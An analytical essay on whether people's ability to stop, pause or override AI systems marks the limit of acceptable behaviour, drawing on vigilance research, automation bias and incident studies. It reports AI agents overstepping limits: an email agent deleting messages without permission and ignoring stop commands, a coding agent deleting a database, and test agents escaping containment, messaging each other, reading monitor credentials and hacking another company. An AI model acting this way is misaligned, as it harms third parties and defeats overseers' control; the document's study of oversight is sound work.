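# Human shutdown and intervention as the limit on autonomous weapons, speech systems and recommender systems

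## What are override, shutdown and intervention, and how could they mark a limit?

Human intervention is any act by which a person changes what an automated machine or program does while it is running. Pressing the red button beside an escalator is an intervention, and so is taking the wheel back from a parking assistant. Many rules and designs for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own rely on the assurance that a person can stop the system if it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that such requirements rarely settle who may press the button, when they may press it, or who is responsible if nobody does.

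Lawmakers and engineers give assurances that humans can intervene in machines that otherwise have little in common. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. A speech system, such as a chatbot or an automated social media account, generates text or voice. A recommender system picks and ranks what each user of a platform sees. A wrong strike takes seconds, a chatbot's bad output can spread over hours, and a recommender's effects may take months to show. If the ability to intervene separated acceptable from runaway behaviour in all three, regulators would have one simple test. For this purpose, behaviour is runaway when it continues outside what the operators intended and they are not correcting it in time.

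### Kinds of intervention

A home heating system illustrates the main kinds of intervention. Turning the heating up for one evening is an override, which replaces one of the system's decisions while the system keeps running. Suspending the heating while the windows are open is a pause. Capping the temperature the controller may choose is a restriction. Restoring last winter's schedule after a botched change is a rollback, a return to an earlier version or setting. Switching off the boiler for good is a shutdown, which ends the system's operation.

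Shutdown is harder to define for software, because one program can run in many places at once. A company may end one deployment (a single service or installation) while the same program keeps running elsewhere. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has "one big switch" for all its machines, but that an AI equivalent is still more of an aspiration. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hall also interviewed, thought that shutting AI down locally was trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but that shutting it down worldwide was almost impossible. A promise that people can shut a system down therefore means little unless it specifies which copies it covers.

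### Pausing a system and stopping it

Engineers design an emergency stop to end a machine's operation as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine, and to be usable by a panicked operator or a bystander. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, contrasts this with intervention in a narrow sense, a temporary change after which the automation takes over again. An emergency stop is still an intervention in the wide sense, which covers every human act that changes a running system. His simplest case of the narrow sense is a self-parking car. The driver sees a group of preschoolers approaching, halts the manoeuvre, and lets it resume once they have passed. The system stays active throughout, and nobody has to restart it.

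Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near highway entrances because cars merging close in front of them trigger unwanted braking. They sometimes forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of the collisions it is meant to prevent. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and alerts the driver. He also observes that when restarting is slow and costly, people avoid an emergency stop and let a faulty process run or improvise a way around it. So the most drastic stop does not always protect people best. But a pause only makes sense if the automation is fit to resume, and a driver who suspects that the brakes are failing wants the truck to stay stopped.

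Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration. Turning a knob on an office coffee machine to add water to one cup is an intervention. If this also changes every later cup, the user has reconfigured the machine, and the next person gets coffee they did not expect. When almost everyone turns the knob, the standard setting is probably wrong. Frequent interventions are therefore evidence of a fault in the system, even if every one succeeds.

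### In, on and out of the loop

Other terms describe where the person stands while the system works. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it, and out of the loop if nobody can override it at the time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch, and one of their examples, a self-driving car, shows every position:

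- In the loop: the car changes lanes only after the driver confirms.
- On the loop: the car picks its own route, and the driver can choose another.
- Out of the loop: the car brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it.

Writers differ on whether setting a system's limits in advance counts as being on the loop. Baum and Laux would still count someone who adjusts the braking sensitivity beforehand as on the loop, in what they call an anticipatory role. Wood (2026), a philosopher writing mainly about weapons, calls a system off the loop whenever nobody can guide or override it after launch, however carefully people set its limits beforehand.

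A gate and a switch differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the driver is distracted, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, while one that needs none follows its own route. Baum and Laux find this difference between two neighbouring steps of an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale, this is just one more increment of machine authority, but the two steps have opposite results when the supervisor is inattentive.

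The labels can also overstate how much control people have over a system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the same positions to weapons: robots that select targets and use force only on a human command, robots that do so under an operator who can override them, and robots that do so without any human input. It counted some weapons with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. Similarly, Wood points out that operators in the loop may press the release button without understanding the situation or the machine. This worry lies behind the demand for "meaningful human control" in the weapons debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises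 consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training material. Companies that promise a human in the loop may therefore be promising quite different human roles.

### Wiener's warning

Doubts about relying on intervention are nearly as old as the computer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular assumption that machines produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore interfere with their operation at any time. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer might not have foreseen.

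Wiener argued that people might work out what such a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless. In the same way, by the time a driver reacts to what he sees, the car may already have hit a wall. Wiener did not claim that the machines were beyond human understanding.

Wiener then wrote that human action depends on feedback, so being able to change a machine's course is not enough, because we may lack the information we need to consider doing so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the body does not report its own position. An operator who has a working switch but doesn't know when to use it is in much the same state. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could apparently have stopped production,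 but the factory bankrupts him with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's warning concerns machines whose operation we "cannot efficiently interfere" with once they have started, because they act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene before they finish. If we use such a machine, he warned, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. He thus relied on choosing the right purpose beforehand rather than on stopping the machine later. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, extends his concern to the current debate on weapons, arguing that the speed and logic of AI targeting leave less room for human judgment even where a human formally remains part of the process.

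### Three readings of the limit

The claim that human intervention marks the limit of acceptable behaviour can mean at least three things, so people who agree with it may still disagree about particular cases.

On the capability reading, a system is acceptable as long as a person can stop it. A law requiring a stop button fits this reading, since an inspector can check for the button before anything has happened. On the event reading, behaviour counts as runaway from the moment a person has to stop it, so the stop is evidence that something went wrong. On the failure reading, behaviour counts as runaway only once attempts to stop it fail, which is close to the everyday sense of a runaway train, whose brakes do not hold.

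A small incident from February 2026 shows how override, shutdown and intervention differ. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta (research on making AI systems do what people intend), had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks by itself. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox, it began deleting messages, although she had told it to ask first. She explained that the instruction was lost during "context compaction", in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to save space (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). Her repeated commands to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and ended it there. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote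 in a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

The table sets what happened beside two invented variants.

| Course of events | Capability reading | Event reading | Failure reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent halts at her first command (invented) | Acceptable | Runaway from that command | Not runaway |
| Her commands fail and she ends it at the computer (actual) | Acceptable, since she could stop it there | Runaway from the first command | Runaway once the first command fails |
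| She is asleep and the agent empties the inbox (invented) | Acceptable, if a sleeping owner counts as able | Not runaway, since nobody stops it | Not runaway, since nobody tries |

The bottom row describes the greatest loss, yet we can't clearly condemn it under any of the readings. A defender of the event reading could answer that a person "has to" stop a system whenever a stop is needed, even if nobody is awake to see the need. With that answer, the defender can condemn the case, but the standard becomes the need for a stop, which someone must define without pointing to any actual intervention. Taken literally, the event reading is also too broad, because it makes the self-parking car a runaway when its driver pauses it for the preschoolers.

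### What a stop needs in order to protect anyone

Whichever reading one prefers, a stop protects people only if several things go right in the same episode.

1. Someone sees the behaviour. A supervisor who reads the logs once a week sees nothing as it happens.
2. That person recognises it as wrong. Wiener's factory owner could look at a warehouse full of bottles and take them for a sign of success.
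3. The person has the authority to stop the system and the will to use it.
4. The command works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a malfunctioning stop button a "pseudo-option", because the person only seems to have influence. Yue's phone gave her one.
5. The stop takes effect before the serious harm happens, which depends on the stopping delay, the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until the system actually halts.

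None of these conditions makes up for the lack of another. For illustration, if each held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold together only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A rule that requires a working stop button secures the fourth condition and leaves the others to chance or to other rules.

Perez describes a case in which bystanders could have stopped a machine but did not. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Beside them was a marked stop button that anyone could press, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Two riders had pulled at him briefly before moving on, so at least some people saw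 he was in trouble and wanted to help. Perhaps they never thought of the button. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by requiring that an overseer know both that the risk exists and which action would avert it. Recognition in the second condition has to include knowing which action to take if the list is to cover the Davis station case.

Their account has four requirements: causal power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. It doesn't list time separately, though time could count as part of causal power, since a person who can act only after the harm has no power to prevent it. Wiener's driver is a good reason to list time separately. He sees the wall, knows what it means, wants to stop and has working brakes, but he sees it too late to stop.

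## Why does intervention usually follow the unanticipated action?

People who supervise automated systems often intervene as late as Wiener's driver, for three reasons. First, they react slowly. Second, designers have already blocked most of the failures they foresaw, so the failures that reach a supervisor are mostly unexpected. Third, stopping a system has drawbacks, so a sensible supervisor lets it run until the signs of trouble are strong enough to justify stopping it. These causes make each other worse, since people take longer to notice and understand a failure that nobody foresaw, and can only guess how much harm it might do.

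A human on the loop nearly always intervenes after the unexpected action, because there is nothing to correct until the system does something unexpected. Whether the intervention comes before the harm depends on how quickly the harm follows the action.

### What prevention leaves for the supervisor

Suppose a system can fail in 100 equally likely ways. Its designers foresee 90 of them, and their safeguards block 95 per cent of the foreseen failures. Out of every 100 failures that would otherwise happen, 4.5 foreseen and 10 unforeseen ones reach the supervisor on average, so about 69 per cent of the failures that reach the supervisor (10 out of 14.5) were unforeseen. In general, if designers foresee a share f of the failures and block a share b of those, the unforeseen share of the failures that reach the supervisor is (1 − f) / (1 − fb).

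Better safeguards raise the share of unforeseen failures among those that reach the supervisor. If the designers block 99 per cent of the foreseen failures, only 10.9 failures get through, but 92 per cent of them are unforeseen. The public is safer, but the supervisor sees fewer failures, and hardly any resemble those in the training manual. Drills don't help much with unforeseen failures, because whoever writes a drill has to think of the failure first.

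People don't always prevent the failures they foresee, though this argument assumes they do. The maker of a lane-keeping system may know that it will misread some roadworks and rely on the driver to take over there, because a system that never misread them would cost too much. A company in a hurry may also list a danger and release the product anyway. So when an intervention follows a failure, investigators still have to ask whether anyone foresaw the failure.

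### Four parts of the stopping delay

The delay in stopping a system has four parts: noticing the problem, interpreting it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. If a customer-service chatbot starts promising refunds the company does not give, someone has to notice the complaints and then work out that the chatbot is at fault, and not a customer who misread the terms. Someone with authority has to decide to take the chatbot down, and the engineers' command has to take effect on every server that runs it.

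If harm accrues at a steady rate r, and the stopping delay is T, then

total harm = r × T + U

where r × T is the harm before the stop, and U is whatever stopping cannot undo: harm already in motion that continues after the system halts. In the chatbot's case, U includes the customers who have booked a trip because of the promised refund.

Suppose a system that produces ten outputs a second goes wrong at five in the afternoon, as the staff leave, and somebody halts it at nine the next morning. In those 16 hours it produces 576,000 outputs. If one in a thousand does harm, 576 harmful outputs occur before the stop. Reducing the time it takes to carry out the stop from a minute to a second would prevent 590 outputs, harmful or not, while noticing the problem an hour sooner would prevent 36,000. Supervisors who lose attention or trust the system too much take longer to notice a problem, and a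 faster button doesn't shorten that delay.

Harm often arrives unevenly. If users pass on what they read, and the harm per hour doubles every hour, then stopping one hour earlier roughly halves the total. In other cases, nearly all the harm comes at once. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the main database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. No supervisor could realistically have gone through all four parts in that time. Only a limit that was automatic or set beforehand could have helped.

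### When letting the system run is the rational choice

An operator who stops a system pays a cost C for certain: lost work, idle staff, annoyed customers. An operator who lets it run risks a harm D, which a stop would have averted, with probability p. The expected loss from letting it run is p × D, so a rational operator stops when

p × D > C, or equivalently p > C / D.

With C = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. Suppose the operator receives 200 warnings a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. Each falls below the threshold, so the operator lets the system run every time, although on average one of the 200 warnings is real. This policy has an expected loss of 100, compared with 200 for stopping every time. But if the warnings are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is real. If one is, investigators will find a warning in the log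 that somebody read and dismissed, which will look like negligence but is by itself only weak evidence of a bad decision.

However, the rule can give the wrong answer if the estimates are wrong. If D is really 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and the operator should have stopped all 200 times, losing 200 to avert an expected loss of 1,000. Past cases give some idea of p and D for a familiar failure, but there are none for a failure nobody foresaw, so people are most likely to get D badly wrong when the failure is new.

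The operator also usually bears the whole loss from stopping, while much of the harm may fall on outsiders. If the operator bears only a tenth of D and considers only its own losses, its threshold for stopping rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

Even an operator with the right numbers can be late, because p and D change as events unfold. Suppose something is wrong, and p starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every hour as evidence accumulates. Meanwhile D, the harm that stopping could still prevent, falls from 100 by 10 an hour. p × D is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after one hour and 1.6 after two, when the operator stops the system. By then a fifth of the harm has happened, although the operator applied the rule correctly at every hourly check.

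One remedy is to reduce the loss that stopping causes. If a brief pause causes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent and all 200 warnings justify a pause. The pauses cause a total loss of 20 and avert an expected loss of 100, provided that each lasts long enough for someone to find out whether the warning is real. This is another reason to prefer Herrmann's timed suspension to the emergency stop. But a pause causes a loss of more than 0.1 if restarting often goes wrong, or if staff stop checking warnings after many false alarms.

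### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, which lets outsiders trace the decisions about stopping in unusual detail and is the source of most of the dates below.

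| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
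| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new monitoring alert comes at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI starts stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks the evaluation altogether |
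| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the family of research models behind most of the attack shut down, then finds one more version and shuts it down too |

Hugging Face detected the activity on its own infrastructure and was the first to stop it there, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

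The runs were first stopped on 19 July, about eleven days and seventeen hours after the agents' first renewed contact with the internet early on 8 July. About 98 per cent of that time had passed before the alert of 19 July. Interpreting the alert and deciding what to do took at most the remaining five and a half hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read 956 stored secrets during those hours, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

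Intervention can come late even when someone in an organisation has noticed the behaviour, because the person with the authority to stop it may not know about it. People at OpenAI noticed something in May and again on 27 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier.

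#### Was the decision of 27 June a mistake?

OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. The staff on call may have expected a test of hacking skills to produce activity that looked like hacking, and the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research environment. They would then have estimated D as small, so even a small loss from stopping the run would have exceeded p × D. If this guess is right, the staff may have reasoned well from a wrong estimate of D. Most of the eventual harm fell on another company, and probably no one had included that harm in the calculation.

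OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", thereby admitting a mistake rather than only a missed opportunity.

It is also unclear whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, fixed the problems it had found, and restarted the evaluations two days later. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again. An earlier stop followed by the same repair and restart might only have changed the date of the attack. Stopping gives people time to find out what went wrong, but it doesn't protect anyone for long if they restart before they know.

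#### Did nobody foresee it?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people had not kept up with what the agents could do. He told reporters that models are now so capable in so many ways that one can lose track of how capable they are in any single one (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This fits the selection argument, because OpenAI had foreseen that models might try to get out and had built and tested a barrier against it. The agents got past the barrier in a way OpenAI had not foreseen and, after the repairs of early July, in another.

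Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, was more critical, saying in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". Its software read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI did not run it on the evaluations in question.

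I think both explanations hold, because people's expectations guide where they monitor as well as what they prevent. Unexpected trouble therefore tends to start where nobody is looking. This doesn't excuse the gap, since a company that knows its expectations are unreliable can decide to monitor every workload.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident after it knew what they were, so the estimate is better evidence about how the monitor would handle a repeat of the July incident than about how it would handle behaviour no one has anticipated.

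### The pauses and the 35-second halt

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. OpenAI said the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Interrupting a single evaluation in June probably cost far less. C therefore also depends on timing, because people can often deal with a problem by a small stop while it is still small.

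The second pause came after an internal research model reached an outside system from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's upgrades since July had proved insufficient. This time, most of the delay came after the alert. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

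Almost 90 per cent of the September delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, while nearly all of the July delay came before the alert. OpenAI had greatly shortened the time it took to notice a problem, but the weakness was now in the response to the alert. Whoever acknowledged it may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would be a reasonable but dangerous assumption. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

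OpenAI now limits how long responders can spend interpreting the most severe alerts from its monitors and deciding what to do. They have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false positive, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule suits unforeseen failures because nobody can sensibly estimate p for them. Its drawback is that the company will pause some harmless work that nobody can clear in half an hour.

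The newest figure for the last part comes from OpenAI. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's 18 November post on its safeguards from training to release, describes a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The mechanism would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody gave an order. In September it might have saved much of the two and a half hours, provided that someone realised the automatic shutdown had failed.

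OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up something worrying. Together, the stated limits allow 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and 35 seconds to halt, a little over an hour in total. A system producing ten outputs a second would produce about 36,350 in that time, including 350 during the 35 seconds. This assumes that the monitors catch the behaviour at once.

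### What 695 recorded incidents contain

Finding where control usually fails requires comparing many cases. In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across incidents involving AI agents, which they defined broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They began with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which gathers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They searched these for agents by product name, tag and title, checked 950 candidates against news reports, and kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

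Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen incidents and described what had broken down between the agent and the people around it. The team turned these descriptions into 12 failure modes over more than sixteen rounds of revision. Both researchers then coded the same 139 incidents independently. Their agreement on the modes (Cohen's κ) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which is good for judgments of this kind. They also classed incidents as low autonomy if a person took part at each step, and high autonomy if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

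Five of the modes bear on stopping and its aftermath. An incident can fall under several, so the rows overlap.

| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The error was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
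| An attempted stop or handover to a human failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo the outcome or properly remedy it | 42 | 22 | 20 |

In these records, unnoticed errors are more than three times as common as failed stops. In one unnoticed error, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a faulty access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw went out in more than 170 apps before anyone caught it. An Australian telecommunications company had a failed stop when its software kept sending out unneeded technicians while staff tried to halt it. On the failure reading, only the Australian case counts as runaway, although the Lovable flaw may well have exposed more people.

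The contrast is sharpest in the third row, where 54 of the 60 incidents involved high autonomy. This makes sense, since an agent that carries out a series of steps before reporting back can do the damage before anyone can object. But Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies in real use. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the contrast may come from newer products or from what journalists chose to cover.

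Their search also missed cases. In a random sample of 280 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the categories are more reliable than the totals.

None of the 12 modes covers a person who sees a warning, can stop the system, and decides to let it run. The staff on call on 27 June did this. News reports rarely record such decisions, because outsiders can see that a system did harm but not that somebody considered stopping it. The study therefore provides evidence about delay but hardly any about the downsides of stopping.

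### Early stops that leave no report

Incident collections would make intervention look late even if it usually came in time, because failures that operators catch early are rarely reported. Suppose people stop 900 out of 1,000 failures before any harm and the other 100 afterwards. If 1 per cent of the early stops and half of the late ones become public, the public record will contain 9 early stops and 50 late ones. A reader would conclude that 85 per cent of stops come too late, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

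The objection is right about the counts. Both collections gather publicly reported cases of harm or controversy, and Wang and colleagues dropped another 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. A case stopped in time was therefore unlikely to enter the sample at either stage. The researchers acknowledge that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear, and neither do failures nobody ever notices. The first gap makes intervention look later than it is, while the second makes it look earlier, because unnoticed failures are never stopped. Nobody knows which gap is larger. It probably varies, with more missing early stops where staff watch closely and more unnoticed failures where the harm is slow and spread over many people.

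The claim that people usually intervene after the unexpected action rests on three mechanisms: selection, delay and the downsides of stopping. Incident counts can't support it, but these mechanisms would operate even if every early stop were recorded. They predict that people act after the unexpected behaviour starts, but not how often people act after serious harm.

OpenAI's stop of 5 July came before the public harm but well after the unexpected action. Staff found a compromised service and took it offline nine days after the agents had compromised it on 26 June. The public heard nothing about this at the time, and if the Hugging Face attack had not followed, the stop might have remained one of the early stops missing from databases. From outside it would have counted as a success, since no other company had suffered a known break-in. Many interventions that never reach a database may also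 come before public harm but well after the unexpected action.

Better records could show how common this is. Wang and colleagues want incident records to show how much an agent did after a person last had input, whether it had to pass any approval point, and whether anyone could undo the result. That would improve reports of failures, but measuring how often people stop systems in time also requires records of stops after which nothing went wrong. Companies hold most of those records. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for instance, should produce a decision for every severe alert, including those that responders clear. If companies published such decisions with their times, outsiders could compare early stops with late ones.

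## Can a person who only supervises act in time?

A supervisor usually has to notice a fault after a long stretch in which nothing went wrong. Psychologists began measuring how well people do this after a problem emerged with radar crews during the Second World War.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

British airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips as a watch went on. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a simulated display, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948. A hand moved round a dial in single steps but occasionally jumped two, about 12 times in half an hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Participants usually watched for two hours and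 pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

The accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' research review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth's figure is modest, but his participants had a signal to catch every two and a half minutes on average. People miss more signals when signals are rarer, and the supervisor of a reliable system may wait weeks for one.

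Tiredness only partly explains why people miss more signals the longer they watch. A watcher can miss a signal because it is hard to tell from the background, or because the watcher wants more evidence before reporting it. In many experiments, participants could still tell signals from the background at the end of the session, but they had become more reluctant to press the button, so they also raised fewer false alarms. Perhaps they had learned how rare the signals were. If so, they resemble an operator who lets a system run because each warning is probably false. A supervisor can therefore catch fewer faults over time even while alert and acting reasonably.

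### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from the vigilance experiments that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults at all, so automatic alarms must do it. Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's 10 per cent, though it may be nearly right for faults that occur once a year. It also leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails.

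Bainbridge's main argument is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of others, often including the hardest. When the automation fails, the process is probably behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But skills fade without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator of an industrial plant moves its output smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After years of monitoring, the former expert may handle the plant like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy control.

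Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who responds to a sudden alarm has no such preparation. The automation can also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the trend until the fault is beyond control.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Her paper explains why taking over becomes harder, but it doesn't measure how much harder.

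### When the computer is silent or wrong

Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that matches the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

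The students dealt with 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid was silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On the six events where the aid was silent, students with it missed an average of 2.44, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65 per cent, although the instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this excessive reliance automation bias. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error.

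Pilots have made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Soldiers have also acted on a computer's wrong classification in war, as when they shot down allied aircraft with Patriot missiles in 2003.

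Even so, the aid raised the students' total score from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. The aid therefore did more good than harm only if an error on one of those 12 events was less than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error. A real cockpit aid would fail far less often than 12 times in 100, but its failures could be much more serious than a missed gauge reading.

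### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving has produced the largest body of measurements on how fast people resume control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from a critical event, or from the car's request to take over, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 55 metres in that time.

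Drivers' average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. Much of this spread reflects how much time drivers had. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers had a 60-second countdown to take over and used almost 20 seconds of it. They could presumably have been faster, but they had no reason to hurry.

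The 2.72-second figure is a poor estimate of the time a supervisor needs. In 486 of the 520 sets of results, the car asked the driver to take over, so the figure mostly leaves out the time a person needs to notice a fault unaided. Nearly all the studies used simulators. The averages exclude drivers who never reacted, and some who reacted quickly braked or steered dangerously hard.

Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe warning time, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Of two earlier reviews they discuss, one judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

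### Supervising software agents

People who supervise a coding agent may look straight at a fault without recognising it, whereas a driver who looks up can at least see the road. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing such agents, the participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was much the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially, so an employer could have learned little about the code from how sure they were.

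*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, and that developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand. It concludes that people have to assess the agent while it works. But an agent can finish a consequential step before anyone can object, as happened in some of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected.

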